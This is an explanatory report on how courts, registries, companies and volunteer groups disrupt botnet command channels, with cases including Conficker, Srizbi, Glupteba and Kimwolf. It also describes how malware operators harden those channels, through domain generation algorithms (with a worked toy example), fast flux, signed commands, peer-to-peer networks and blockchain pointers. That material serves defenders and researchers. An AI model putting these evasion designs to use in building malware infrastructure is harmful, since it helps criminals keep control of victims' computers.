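# Civil seizure orders and industry working groups in malware disruption

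## What does it take to cut malware off from its operators?

A botnet is a set of infected computers that one operator can command together. Operators use botnets to send spam, steal bank logins, spread ransomware or flood websites with traffic, and most owners of the infected computers notice nothing. To send instructions, the operator needs a command channel, which can run through domains, servers or direct connections between the infected computers. Malware disruption means breaking that channel. Police do this, as do private companies, which obtain court orders in secret, and volunteer groups of researchers and network staff, who persuade the firms that run the internet's naming system to act. They can all do it without first arresting the operator or even knowing who the operator is.

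### From infection to the first instruction

Conficker, a worm (malware that copies itself across networks), appeared in late 2008 and infected Windows PCs. According to *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), it breaks in by sending a Windows service more data than the program has set aside room for, and the excess runs as code. Conficker then switches off automatic updates and Windows' own defences. Owners could have blocked the break-in by installing a fix that Microsoft published on 23 October 2008, about a month before the first variant in Piscitello's chronology, but millions of machines were still infected.

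The PC now has to find its operator. It uses a domain generation algorithm (DGA) to compute a list of domain names from the date, and the operator, who has the same code, registers a few of those names in advance. A registrar sells the names, holds the customer's contact and payment details, and can suspend any name it sold. A registry keeps the master list of names under one ending, such as .com, and can suspend any of them, whichever registrar sold it.

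The PC then looks up the domain name in the domain name system (DNS), the distributed directory that turns names into the numerical addresses of computers. It sends the name to a lookup server, usually run by its internet provider. That server queries the registry's machines, which return the name servers responsible for the domain, and one of those returns the address. The internet provider can withhold the answer or drop traffic to the address, but only for its own customers. If the registry removes the name from its published list, the lookup fails everywhere.

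Once the PC has an address, it connects to the server and downloads instructions or new code. The company that hosts the server can switch it off, but the operator can then rent another server and point the same domain at it. A PC infected with Conficker runs new code only if the code has a valid cryptographic signature, and presumably only the worm's writers hold the signing key. A defender who takes over the domain can therefore receive the PC's connection but cannot use it to run a removal program on the PC.

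The registry has the widest choice of tools of all these companies. ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates the domain name system, lists them in its *Framework for Registry Operator to Respond to Security Threats*. The registry can put a name on hold, which stops it from working and is easy to undo. Deleting the name works less well, because the malware's operator can register it again. The registry can also change the name servers, so that traffic for the domain goes somewhere else. If nobody has registered the name yet, the registry can block it or create it under its own control.

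Registries and registrars can act only on a whole domain, not on a single page or subdomain. In a hypothetical example from ICANN, a phishing page appears on one franchisee's subdomain of a car dealership's site, autobrand.tld. Suspending the domain would cut off the company's email and every other franchisee, so the registrar tells the owner to remove the page instead. Botnet operators often register their own domains, and suspending those harms nobody else. When they use a hacked website, the hosting company or the site's owner is better placed to act than the registry or registrar.

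### Generic and country-code endings

The ending of a domain name determines whom a defender can press to act. ICANN has contracts with the registries of generic endings such as .com and .org, and with the registrars that sell names under them. Since 5 April 2024, those contracts have required both to act against malware, botnets and phishing. ICANN's *Compliance With DNS Abuse Obligations in the Registrar Accreditation Agreement* explains that a registrar with usable evidence must "promptly take the appropriate mitigation action(s)". A registry must at least pass the evidence to the registrar or take action itself.

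ICANN set no deadline for registrars and registries to act, reasoning that cases differ too much. In one of its worked examples, a registrar suspends a fake bank login page within two business days of the report. In another, police ask a registry to redirect the domain names that a botnet's malware computes, and the registry does so within six hours of finishing its investigation. ICANN puts no limit on how long that investigation may take.

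Between April 2024 and 5 December 2025, ICANN opened 463 investigations under the new duty and issued four formal notices of breach, according to its *Contractual Compliance Update* (2026). These figures cover phishing and some spam as well as botnets. So few notices could mean that registrars comply once ICANN writes to them, or that ICANN rarely enforces the duty strictly. The duty does not require a registrar that learns of one bad domain to check the other domains in the same customer's account, according to webhosting.today's *ICANN meets June 8* (2026). ICANN began a formal process in 2026 that may change this.

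None of this covers country-code endings such as .se or .uk. ICANN tells complainants that it has no contractual authority over these endings and refers complainants to the national manager. Policy for these endings is mostly local, and governments have the final say, according to the summary in Digital Watch's *Principles and guidelines for the delegation and administration* (2005).

Local policy can differ greatly from ICANN's. In ICANN's *ccTLDs and Registrars Tackling DNS Abuse* (2026), the transcript of a June meeting, the manager of Sweden's .se registry explained that the registry does not act on what people do with a domain. When it sees abuse, it asks for proof that the registrant's details are correct and deactivates the name if they are not. Otherwise, it leaves the matter to the police or others. Reporting a .se domain for controlling a botnet may therefore trigger an identity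 check, which an operator using a real person's details would presumably pass. Norway's registry also declines to judge content, but its head, Hilde Thunem, pointed out that other national registries do judge it and that each one's approach depends heavily on local law.

Malware authors can spread their domain names across as many top-level domains as they like, so a defender may need cooperation from dozens of registries under dozens of legal systems. In 2009, some country-code registries refused to block Conficker's domain names without a court order. A US court can order Verisign, the American company that runs .com, to act, but that order does not by itself bind a registry in Sweden.

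### Three kinds of authority

The simplest authority is the provider's own consent. Hosting companies, registrars and registries generally reserve the right in their terms to cut off abusive customers, and a researcher with good evidence can ask them to use it. ICANN's voluntary framework encourages registries to give an assessment within 24 hours of acknowledging a request, but always leaves them the option of doing nothing. The weakness of this approach is that providers can struggle to know which requests to trust. In the *CPH DNS Abuse Comm Update* (2026), John Crain of ICANN asked how a registry that receives a list of, say, 10,000 future domain names can know that somebody has checked it properly, or that the people who want control of those names should have it. By his account, the industry has no settled answer. Microsoft puts more pressure behind its requests. One of its programmes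 uses copyright law, in the United States the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, to get malicious infrastructure removed without a lawsuit.

A civil court order compels providers to act. A company that the botnet has harmed sues the operators, whose names it often does not know, and asks a judge to order registries, registrars and hosting companies to cut the command channel. It usually asks for an *ex parte* order, which a judge grants after hearing only the applicant, so that the operators are not warned before they can move. The first order is typically a temporary restraining order, which holds until the court can hear both sides. Piscitello (2012), in *Guidance for Preparing Domain Name Orders, Seizures & Takedowns*, advises lawyers to specify whether each name should stop working or point somewhere new, who will control it, and at what time everyone must act, since several companies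 may have to act at once. An order can also cover an innocent person's domain that happens to match a name the malware computes. Piscitello writes that the registry could note the conflict but would ultimately obey. Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, which has operated since 2008, is the main user of these orders.

The state runs the criminal process, which covers investigation, warrants, seizure, arrest and prosecution. It is the only one of the three approaches that can put an operator in prison, and it normally requires police in several countries to work together. The case against Avalanche, a botnet active from about 2009, seems to have begun in Germany and ended with coordinated international action in 2016. Private and public work often overlap. Microsoft, for example, passes cases to prosecutors. It credits its cooperation with police worldwide with more than 780 arrests, but does not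 break that total down by case.

### Sinkholes, disruption and remediation

If a registry puts a botnet's domain on hold, an infected PC that looks up the domain gets no address and tries again later. The operator loses contact with the PC, but nobody learns that it is infected. Defenders therefore often prefer to redirect the domain to a sinkhole, a server they run. The PC then connects to the sinkhole as it would have connected to the operator, and the sinkhole records the PC's internet address and the time.

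Those records can be used to find the victims. Microsoft passes its sinkhole data to internet providers and national computer emergency teams, which can trace an address to a customer or an organisation. Gabriel Andrews, who spoke for law enforcement at the same ICANN session as Crain, said the aim is to tell a business, a town or a hospital that a machine on its network is compromised. The records may contain personal data, so privacy law limits what the holder of a sinkhole can do with them.

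The measures described so far are forms of disruption, which cuts the operator off from the infected computers. Remediation, which means cleaning those computers, is much harder to finish because somebody has to reach each owner and the owner has to act. Defenders disrupted Conficker's command channel, yet in October 2009, about a year after the worm appeared, the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks infections, estimated that some seven million systems were still infected. Crain recalled that people in the domain industry had concentrated on blocking communication "because we're DNS guys", while police and security staff cared more about reaching victims.

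Piscitello's 2012 guidance describes a type of court order labelled "seize and operate". It allows the party that obtained the order to run its own command server and send infected machines instructions that disable the malware. This works only if the malware accepts such instructions, and it means running commands on computers whose owners never agreed to it.

Disruption has to continue until infected PCs are cleaned, because each one keeps trying new domain names for as long as it runs. Andrews warned that a single missed domain lets the operator send new instructions to every infected machine and regain control. According to Crain, some registries still block hundreds of thousands of names, many of which arguably no longer need blocking, because the registries had no system for blocking a name only on the days when it was necessary.

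### Two meanings of "faster"

Companies and volunteers turned to civil orders and voluntary agreements partly because they did not want to wait for arrests. Are these methods faster than criminal process? Could any of the three keep up with an adaptive AI adversary, meaning an attack that an AI system runs mostly or entirely by itself, changing its infrastructure whenever defenders cut part of it off?

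"Faster" can mean less time between finding a command channel and first breaking it. Preparation takes up much of that time on any route, because someone has to analyse the malware, list the domains and servers, and coordinate everyone who must act. If the operator doesn't know about the plan, a few extra weeks of preparation mean more victims, but the disruption can still succeed.

Once the operator knows about the defenders and starts setting up new domains, the delay that matters is the time needed to seize each new one. For malware that produces a new list of names every day, Piscitello judged in his 2010 review that waiting even one day for a court order can hold back the response. Avalanche's names, by contrast, were predictable. Investigators worked out the algorithm, and US courts granted seizure orders for hundreds of thousands of domains, covering the whole of the following year.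 The investigators then had to return each year for the next year's names. Andrews thinks this cannot scale to many botnets in many countries and would end up overloading the courts, so he wants registries to act voluntarily.

Microsoft has tried to speed up later seizures in its civil cases by using court monitors. The court appoints a monitor who can approve the seizure of new domains under an existing order, so Microsoft does not have to file a new lawsuit each time. In theory, the first seizure is slow and later ones are quick.

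The two meanings differ most when the attacker can rebuild quickly. At the ICANN session in March 2026, an audience member asked whether sinkholing would still work as DGAs grew more sophisticated, perhaps with the help of AI. Crain replied that defenders can use the same tools as attackers. Andrews thought sinkholing would still work if defenders know the domains. Avalanche's investigators knew them a year ahead because every copy of the malware contained the algorithm. Defenders can't work out the domains this way if the attacker picks each new one only after losing the last.

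## How do malware authors make command channels hard to seize?

Every copy of a malware program contains some way of finding its operator, which a defender who obtains a copy can study. Malware authors have responded by moving the operator's current address out of the program and into places where fewer companies can remove it. Many botnets combine several ways of finding the operator, so an infected computer tries another when one fails.

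### Fixed addresses and fixed domains

The simplest malware contains the IP address of one server. Infected computers connect to it without a DNS lookup, so registries and registrars play no part. But the hosting company can switch the server off, and network operators can discard all traffic to its address, which is called null-routing. Infected computers then keep trying to reach an address that no longer responds. *The Challenges of Blockchain-Based Naming Systems for Malware Defenders* describes this as a "sunk cost" problem because the malware's operator can't tell those computers where to connect next and loses the use of them.

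Some operators reduce the risk from seizure by running many servers. DanaBot, a malware family first seen in 2018, had nearly 150 active command servers on an average day in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals move deeper into networks, hiding in edge infrastructure*. It was highly active until an international police operation that May, and it returned in November.

If malware finds its server through a domain instead of an IP address, the operator can replace a lost server, but the domain becomes the weak point. Randall and colleagues judge any such naming system by how hard it is to remove a single name and how much harm a defender would do by blocking the whole system. Blocking all of DNS would do great harm, since no company or internet provider could do without it. But a single domain is easy to remove, because every domain has an identifiable company in charge of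 it.

### Fast flux

Fast flux hides the command server behind a changing set of relays. The operator uses some of the infected computers as relays and lists their addresses under a domain for a few minutes at a time. When an infected computer looks up the domain, it gets the address of a relay, which passes its traffic on to the real server. Blocking one relay achieves little because the domain soon points to others. A hosting company can't help either, because the relays are often home PCs and they hide the real server. In a variant called double flux, the operator also rotates the name servers that answer for the domain.

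The relays all still depend on one domain name. If the registry puts the domain on hold or redirects it to a sinkhole, every relay drops out of use at once, so a court order to the registry works just as it would for a domain with a single server. The rotation of addresses can also reveal the botnet, but large legitimate websites rotate their addresses too, so a detection system has to distinguish them.

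### Domain generation algorithms

With a domain generation algorithm (DGA), the operator can lose any one domain without losing the command channel. A toy DGA might compute each day's name from the day and month. For 5 December, it starts from 512, multiplies by 17, adds 5 and keeps the last three digits, which gives 709. Dividing 709 by 26 leaves a remainder of 7, which stands for h when letters are numbered from a = 0. Repeating the steps from 709 gives g, then d, u and v, so the day's domain is hgduv.example (.example is reserved for illustrations). For 6 December, the algorithm starts from 612 and gives twfqh.example.

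The domain names look random, but anyone who has the rule that generates them can compute them for any date. The operator depends on this because the infected computers and the operator must arrive at the same name without exchanging a message. This predictability also let the investigators of Avalanche seize names up to a year ahead.

Defenders have to block far more names than the operator has to register, though. Suppose a rule produces 1,000 names a day, each infected computer tries 50 of them at random, and the operator registers one. Each computer then has a 5% chance of reaching the operator that day. If the operator registers one name every day for 30 days, the chance of at least one contact is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. The operator would have bought 30 names, while defenders would have had to block all 30,000 to rule out contact. A later version of Conficker computed 50,000 names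 in a single day. Randall and colleagues say this kind of blocking takes a lot of effort but note that defenders have done it successfully.

A malware author can prevent defenders from working out domain names in advance by seeding the rule that generates them with something nobody knows ahead of time, such as a share price. The operator can't work out the names in advance either, and has to register one on the day, in competition with any defender who has the rule.

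### Signed commands

Many malware authors, including Conficker's, use digital signatures so that a defender who takes over a domain can't give orders to the malware. The operator keeps a private key, and every copy of the malware contains the matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce one.

In Kimwolf, for example, a botnet made up mostly of Android TV boxes, an infected box accepts commands only after the server sends it a message validly signed with the operator's private key. *Kimwolf Exposed* describes how XLab, a Chinese research team, took over one of the botnet's domains at the start of December 2025. Without the key, the team could see boxes connecting but not command them. Over three days, it saw about 2.7 million internet addresses, with a peak of 1.83 million on 4 December. Home connections change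 address often, so these are not counts of devices, but XLab estimates that Kimwolf had infected more than 1.8 million devices.

The peak came on a day when someone else took down other Kimwolf domains, and the boxes that had lost their usual servers connected to XLab's sinkhole instead. A sinkhole can therefore receive connections from more of a botnet when defenders cut the other channels at the same time. The operators then replaced the domains in their malware, and XLab's daily count fell to around 200,000.

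When bots accept only signed commands, police who seize the private key could give orders to the whole botnet, and an operator who loses the key can no longer command it.

### Peer-to-peer networks

In a peer-to-peer botnet, infected computers get their instructions from each other. Each one keeps a list of others and regularly checks them for newer instructions. The operator sends a command to a few computers, and it spreads from there. There may be no domain to suspend and no central server to switch off. Signing is especially important here, because without it any computer in the network could inject its own commands.

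Peer-to-peer botnets are vulnerable because infected computers have to rely on other machines they can't verify. A researcher can run a machine that behaves like an infected one, ask its neighbours for their lists of addresses, and work through the network address by address. Defenders can also fill those lists with their own machines until the infected ones lose contact with each other, which is how police and companies broke up GameOver Zeus in 2014. A newly infected computer needs a few working addresses to start from, so defenders can attack those as well. A court can authorise this kind of operation and order internet providers to help, but there is no single company it could order to turn the botnet off.

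Phorpiex, which spreads ransomware and blackmail emails, uses a peer-to-peer design alongside ordinary servers. It averages about 125,000 infections a day, about 70,000 of them in the peer-to-peer part, according to figures from the security company BitSight cited in VPNCentral's *Phorpiex botnet keeps evolving as operators push ransomware, sextortion, and crypto-clipping malware*.

### Pointers on ordinary platforms

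Some malware reads the address of its command server from a social media post or profile, usually in disguised form. The operator changes servers by editing the post. To a company's security staff, this traffic looks like an employee opening a popular website, and they can hardly block the whole site.

As with DNS, though, one company controls each entry. Randall and colleagues point out that firms such as Facebook and Twitter have the ability, the motive and sometimes a legal duty to delete such posts. A court can easily order them to act. The operator can open another account, but loses control of computers programmed to check only the old one, unless the malware has a second way of finding its operator.

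### Pointers on a public blockchain

A blockchain is a ledger that thousands of computers copy and nobody can edit. Cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin use one to record payments. A Bitcoin payment can include a note of up to 80 bytes, which is enough for an encrypted domain name. The malware contains the address of the operator's Bitcoin wallet. If its usual servers stop responding, the malware looks up the wallet's latest payment, decrypts the note and connects to the domain named there.

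Nozomi Networks' *A Deep Dive into Glupteba Internals* explains that nobody can delete the note and only the holder of the wallet's private key can publish a new one. A defender therefore cannot post a false pointer to a sinkhole. Blocking Bitcoin altogether would hurt its many legitimate users. In theory, the design has both properties that Randall and colleagues look for.

The same permanence also exposes the operator's past activity, because every old pointer stays public. Nozomi Networks, an industrial security company, searched the entire Bitcoin blockchain for notes it could decrypt with keys from Glupteba, a Windows botnet, and reconstructed more than three years of the operators' activity. In *EtherHiding Under the Hood*, analysts used a similar method to recover a year of another malware family's server addresses from a different blockchain.

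### Google's case against Glupteba

Glupteba stole passwords, mined cryptocurrency on its victims' computers and rented out their internet connections. On 7 December 2021, Google announced that it had disrupted the botnet, which then controlled about a million Windows devices, and had sued its operators in federal court in New York. Google's *New action to combat cyber crime* calls the suit the first against a botnet that used a blockchain. Google's claims included computer fraud, trademark infringement and racketeering, and it sought a temporary restraining order to support the technical disruption.

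Hosting companies and the network firm Cloudflare had already taken down servers and put warning pages in front of the botnet's domains. Over the previous year, Google had also removed about 63 million Google Docs files that spread the malware and closed 1,183 Google accounts and 870 advertising accounts, according to its *Disrupting the Glupteba operation*. Google warned that the operators would probably try to regain control through Bitcoin. Its complaint, quoted in a reader comment on Schneier on Security's *Google Shuts Down Glupteba Botnet, Sues Operators* (2021), states that nobody could eradicate the botnet entirely without neutralising its blockchain component. The Record's *Google disrupts Glupteba botnet, files lawsuit against two Russians* (2021) also reported that this Bitcoin fallback left the operators in control of the infected computers.

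The blockchain shows how quickly the botnet's operators reacted. They registered three new domains on 6 December, presumably because their servers were already failing, and published pointers to them on 7, 8 and 9 December. On 12 December, they added a server on Tor, a network that hides a server's location. Replacing a pointer therefore took about a day. This does not mean that the botnet recovered, and the pointers stopped on 29 December. Nozomi Networks believes that Google's action cut this campaign short.

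New pointers appeared at the start of June 2022. The operators used 17 wallets, up from four in the 2021 campaign, and about ten times as many Tor servers. Nozomi Networks thinks they spread the pointers over more wallets partly to make researchers' work harder.

Meanwhile, two of the people Google had sued, Dmitry Starovikov and Alexander Filippov, were contesting the case through a New York lawyer. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2022), a security news site that followed the court record, the defendants offered in September 2022 to hand over the private keys to Glupteba's Bitcoin wallets. In return, they wanted a million dollars each, legal fees and a promise that Google would not report them to the police. With the keys, Google could have published the next pointer itself, but it refused, called the offer extortionate and reported it. Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Default Judgment, Sanctions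 in Glupteba Botnet Suit* (2022) reports that on 15 November 2022 the judge entered a default judgment against the defendants for trying to mislead the court. She also ordered them and their lawyer to pay Google's legal fees, and the lawyer asked her to reconsider.

Google measured a 78% fall in infected computers over the year after the disruption. Google's *A ruling in our legal case against the Glupteba botnet* credits the steps its threat analysts took, but also reports that the operators had resumed activity on some non-Google platforms. Google's figure does not separate the effect of cutting the command channel from that of removing millions of files that spread the malware. The effect of the lawsuit is even harder to isolate.

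The fall did not last. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, saw Glupteba infecting devices worldwide again from December 2022, and found a widespread campaign in 2023. By then, the malware could also install itself in the part of the disk that holds the code that runs before Windows starts, which makes it harder to detect and remove. Infections are also cheap to replace, because Glupteba's operators buy many of theirs from services that install malware for a fee. Unit 42 found one service charging $70 per thousand computers outside Europe and the United States, or about $70,000 for a million.

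### What defenders can still cut

Malware that looks up its command server's address on a blockchain still has to reach that server. Glupteba's blockchain entries pointed to ordinary domains, which registries can suspend, or to Tor servers. Company networks can often block Tor entirely because few of their users need it.

The infected computer also has to read the blockchain, but a full copy takes far more storage and processing power than malware can use unnoticed. Most malware therefore queries a gateway, a service that looks up blockchain records on request. Glupteba usually used two public websites, blockchain.com and blockstream.info. Randall and colleagues argue that a court can order most gateways to stop looking up a particular name, much as it can order a registrar to suspend a domain.

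Randall and colleagues describe two cases in which pressure on gateways worked without a court order. OpenNIC, a volunteer-run lookup service, used to handle names ending in .bit, which are stored on a blockchain called Namecoin. Security companies began blocking OpenNIC's servers because malware used them, and in June 2019 the volunteers voted to drop .bit. In 2021, another gateway, BDNS, lost seven domains and a server. It kept running for a while on addresses the defenders had missed, but had stopped working by August 2022. They conclude that defenders should list all of a gateway's addresses before shutting them down together.

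Malware can avoid gateways by including a light client, a small program that reads a blockchain directly. Defenders could then target the computers that introduce new members to the network, but that would also lock out legitimate new members, and a malware author could supply a different list of computers to contact. Taking over the blockchain would require more than half of its computing power. That is hardly realistic for Bitcoin, but a single group controlled more than 60% of Namecoin's computing power in 2014.

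After a takedown of the Kimwolf botnet on 4 December 2025, XLab found a new version with six new domains within two days. After another takedown on 10 December, it found a new version within one day. FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets* reports that the operators restored some null-routed servers within hours. On 12 December, they switched to the Ethereum Name Service, a directory of names on the Ethereum blockchain, where they could change the server address by updating one record.

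A newer version, which Unit 42 found in February 2026, tries five public Ethereum gateways in random order, then a Tor server if they all fail. In March, US authorities and partners in other countries seized command servers belonging to Kimwolf and three other botnets. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* concludes that the new design leaves investigators with no company to serve with an order and no domain record to seize.

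Identifiable services run the five gateways, and a court with jurisdiction over them could probably order each to refuse lookups for Kimwolf's name. The order would have to reach all five at about the same time, and the Tor server would still be running. Unit 42 advises organisations to watch for TV boxes that contact these gateways rather than block the gateways outright, since the gateways have legitimate users. It also found a sixth gateway in some samples and believes, with moderate confidence, that Kimwolf's operators run it. They would not obey an order to filter lookups, but the gateway runs on a rented server in Dallas, which the hosting company could switch off.

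### How common each design is

Fixed addresses and domains are probably still the norm for command channels. The *Botnet Threat Update* (2026) from Spamhaus, which tracks spam and malware, counts 14,952 command servers in the first half of 2026, 30% fewer than in the previous six months. It sorts them by malware, location and provider, not by how infected computers find them. But more than 84% of the activity among its 20 most common malware families comes from remote-control programs and security-testing kits, which users typically set up with a fixed address or domain.

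Malware operators also still use domains heavily. Spamhaus lists about 18,700 command domains under the 20 most abused endings. Half are under .com, where a US court can order their seizure, and about 15% are under country-code endings such as .cn and .ru. The count does not separate domains computed by a DGA from those an operator chose, and it excludes posts on ordinary platforms.

The main evidence on fast flux suggests a decline. A relay network that Spamhaus calls FluBot, which served several malware families, dropped out of Spamhaus's top 20 in early 2026. The smallest family still on that list had 65 servers, so FluBot may have shrunk without disappearing. The Phorpiex figures show that peer-to-peer control is still in use, but one botnet is little evidence of how common it is.

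Blockchain pointers have spread since 2022, when Randall and colleagues found plenty of abuse on the older naming blockchains but little sign of it on Ethereum's. Google traces EtherHiding, the practice of storing malicious code or data in programs on a blockchain, to a criminal campaign in September 2023, and has since seen North Korean hackers use it. Magee, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *New Group on the Block*, describe a criminal group that combines it with hacked WordPress sites. In May 2026, Trend Micro analysed a campaign that had kept such a channel running for nearly a year. A loader called Aeternum takes its commands from the Polygon blockchain, according to TechRadar's *Hackers can now launch massive 2Tbps attacks*. VPNCentral's *Void Botnet Uses Ethereum Smart Contracts to Keep Its Command Channel Online* reports a ready-made version on sale for $600, so buyers no longer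 need to build the design themselves.

These cases show that many kinds of attacker can use the technique, but not what share of botnets use it. Large botnets can still depend on servers that defenders can take away. In late October 2026, an operation led by Google took away the servers behind a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android devices, according to The Hacker News' *Google Disrupts 1.3 Million-Device Android Botnet* (2026). The backdoor is still on the devices, and their owners cannot remove it.

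The table assumes a court that can compel companies in its own country but has no direct power over those abroad.

| Design | Who can cut it | Does a court order reach them? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed address | Hosting company; internet providers | Yes, if they are in the court's country |
| Fixed domain | Registrar or registry | Yes for .com in a US court; often not for foreign country-code endings |
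| Fast flux | Registrar or registry of the domain | As for a fixed domain; an order to a hosting company achieves little |
| DGA | Every registry whose endings the algorithm uses | Only in part if the endings span many countries |
| Peer-to-peer | Defenders who join the network; internet providers | It can authorise or support the work, but no single company can end the botnet |
| Pointer on a platform | The platform company | Usually yes |
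| Pointer on a blockchain | Nobody can delete the record; gateways can refuse lookups, and hosts or registries can cut the server or domain it names | Not the record; some gateways, hosts and registries |

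## How did the Conficker Working Group block the worm's domains?

In its 2009 campaign against Conficker, the Conficker Working Group, a coalition of companies, researchers and registries, relied mainly on pre-registration, which means registering or blocking a botnet's computed domain names before the operator can take them. A few months earlier, one company had tried this alone against another botnet and had run out of money.

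### Srizbi in November 2008

Srizbi was a botnet of Windows PCs that sent billions of spam emails a day. Its command servers were at McColo, a hosting company, and in November 2008 the providers that connected McColo to the internet cut it off. According to Piscitello, antivirus companies reported that spam temporarily fell by 60–75%.

The malware had a fallback, however. When the PCs couldn't reach McColo, they computed a new handful of domain names every three days and looked for instructions there. FireEye, a Californian security company, worked out the algorithm and began buying the names before the operators could. *Massive botnet returns from the dead, starts spamming* (Keizer, 2008) reports that FireEye had bought a couple of hundred when it decided it could not afford more. The operators took over on 25 November, one day after FireEye stopped, according to *Cyber Security Community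 Joins Forces to Defeat Conficker Worm* (Krebs, 2009).

The PCs then connected to new command servers in Estonia, which immediately sent them an updated version of the malware. This version contained the addresses of the Estonian servers, so buying the next set of names would no longer have cut the PCs off. FireEye had identified more than 100,000 infected PCs by then. Its chief security content officer, Fengmin Gong, told Keizer that registering the domains had only been a way to gain time to clean those machines.

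### Five hundred names a day

Conficker's first version, variant A, appeared on 21 November 2008. From 26 November, each infected PC computed 250 domain names a day under .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz, and tried them every three hours. *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009), a study from the research institute SRI International, found that every PC computed the same 250 names each day. An operator who held just one of them could therefore reach every variant A machine online that day.

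Variant B followed on 29 December. It generated another 250 names a day and added the country-code endings .cn, .ws and .cc. The two variants' lists did not overlap, so defenders now had 500 names a day to cover. Porras and colleagues estimated fewer than one million active infections for A and fewer than three million for B. Other estimates went as high as 15 million.

Predicting the names was fairly easy. Porras's team infected PCs in its laboratory, moved their clocks forward and watched which names the worm looked for. The team found that researchers and antivirus companies already owned hundreds of these names. Most of these owners wanted to count infections, and nobody was coordinating them. One researcher told Krebs that he had registered some of the names to the FBI and Microsoft. The FBI was meanwhile investigating people who had recently registered Conficker domains.

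Support Intelligence, a San Francisco security firm, was registering 500 names a day at its own expense and pointing them at researchers' sinkholes. CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and the Industry Response*, which reprints part of a Microsoft security report, puts the cost of 500 names at thousands of dollars a day, with no foreseeable end. Microsoft and a few other companies contributed, but Piscitello still describes the arrangement as unsustainable and too great a burden on one person. On 28 January 2009, Support Intelligence contacted ICANN, hoping the registries would reduce or refund the fees.

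### The Atlanta meeting and ICANN's waivers

A registry can block a name without buying it, so blocking names at the registry costs much less than registering them. But ICANN's contracts stopped the registries for generic top-level domains from setting names aside. A registry that wanted to register a name to itself had to go through an accredited registrar, and ICANN charged fees on the transaction.

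In late January, Microsoft asked Neustar, which ran .biz, to block Conficker's domains there. Neustar asked ICANN to waive its fees. ICANN had never received such a request, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security that draws on interviews with 15 of the working group's members.

On 3 February, several of the people involved, who were in Atlanta for an ICANN event on domain name system security, briefed ICANN's senior management and lawyers, the FBI, and the companies that ran the five generic endings. The companies volunteered to block the names. ICANN's management agreed to consider treating Conficker as an exception to the contracts so that the blocking could continue until 1 April. It gave its approval verbally and waived all the fees, according to ICANN's *Expedited Registry Security Request Process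 Posted* (2009).

From then on, researchers regularly computed the names and sent each registry its share, and the registry blocked them or pointed them at one of six sinkholes. ICANN's staff dealt with the country-code registries. The group had worried most about .cn, but the Chinese authorities agreed to cooperate soon after a public holiday. Some analysts told The Rendon Group that China took over names that were already registered, without first checking who owned them.

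Microsoft announced the coalition on 12 February and offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest and conviction of the worm's authors. By that day, the group had registered every Conficker name for the next ten days. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, also worked with the lookup service OpenDNS to compute a year's worth of names, and OpenDNS redirected lookups of those names to the group's sinkholes. An infected PC that used OpenDNS therefore couldn't reach the operator through one of those domains, even if the operator had registered it.

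Rick Wesson, who ran Support Intelligence, told Krebs that it was too soon to declare victory because the next worm of this kind could use far more domain names. Within weeks, a new version of Conficker was using far more of them.

### Variant C

On about 16 February, the worm's author released a modified variant B that could receive updates without looking up a domain. A much larger rewrite followed in late February. SRI and most of the working group called these versions B++ and C. Microsoft called them C and D, so "Conficker.D" in Microsoft's documents is variant C in most other accounts.

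From 1 April 2009, variant C generated 50,000 domain names a day across 110 domain endings, according to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009). The Rendon Group sometimes gives the number of endings as 116. Once a day, each infected PC tried 500 of the names, chosen at random. Variant C could also pass signed updates directly from one infected PC to another, without using a domain. Some members of the working group thought this was the real threat and the 50,000 names were a decoy to use up their time.

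The group could no longer afford to buy the names. If 500 a day cost thousands of dollars, 50,000 a day would have cost hundreds of thousands. The registries had to block them instead, and most of the top-level domains belonged to countries that had not yet taken part in the campaign.

### More than 100 registries in under three weeks

The group had less than three weeks to organise the blocking before 1 April. ICANN had never tried to coordinate all the country-code registries in an emergency, and some of its contact details were out of date or led to people with no authority to act. ICANN staff sent each registry a list of the worm's domain names under its ending, and the working group supplied a briefing on the threat and what the registry would have to do. Some companies could help with several endings at once, such as Afilias, which ran the technical systems for about a dozen countries,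 including Honduras, Belize and India.

Language was sometimes a problem, and one registry accused ICANN of threatening it. Other registries had to find out whether their national rules allowed them to block domain names.

Somebody also had to check every list for names that already had owners. Even the shorter lists of the older variants had included a Southwest Airlines domain that millions of infected PCs were due to contact on 13 March. The airline pointed the domain at one of the group's sinkholes before then. If the group could not establish that a site was legitimate, the registrar or registry took it down. Occasionally the site belonged to an innocent owner, who got it back after complaining.

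Accounts differ on how many registries agreed to block the names. Microsoft states that ICANN had persuaded the registries for all 110 endings to cooperate by 1 April. Piscitello, who was on ICANN's security staff, writes that some country-code registries would not block the names on their lists without a court order. The Rendon Group found that the vast majority cooperated, while a few said that registering the names as requested would break domestic rules. It links the demands for court orders to names that already had an owner, which may explain part of the disagreement. Piscitello's account of the refusals is probably more reliable, because ICANN's staff contacted the registries. Nobody seems to have published a list of the registries that refused.

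### What a missed name was worth

Even a few unblocked domains could let the operator reach many infected machines. Each variant C machine tried 500 of the day's 50,000 names, so an operator who controlled one name would reach about 1% of the machines that day. With k names, the operator would reach about 1 − 0.99ᵏ of the machines, because each machine would miss all k names with a probability of about 0.99ᵏ.

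The table assumes that the operator registers every name the defenders fail to block.

| Names left to the operator | Share of names blocked | Machines reached that day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.998% | 1% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 10% |
| 69 | 99.86% | 50% |
| 230 | 99.54% | 90% |
| 500 | 99% | 99% |

Blocking 99% of the names would have left about 99% of the machines within the operator's reach. To cut the operator off from half the machines, the defenders could miss at most 68 of the 50,000 names.

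If the algorithm spread its names evenly, each of the 110 endings would have had about 455 a day. By the same calculation, a single registry that refused to block any of its names would have left the operator enough to reach about 99% of the machines. Registering all 455 might have cost the operator thousands of dollars, based on Microsoft's figure for 500, but the operator would have needed them for only one day to send out an update.

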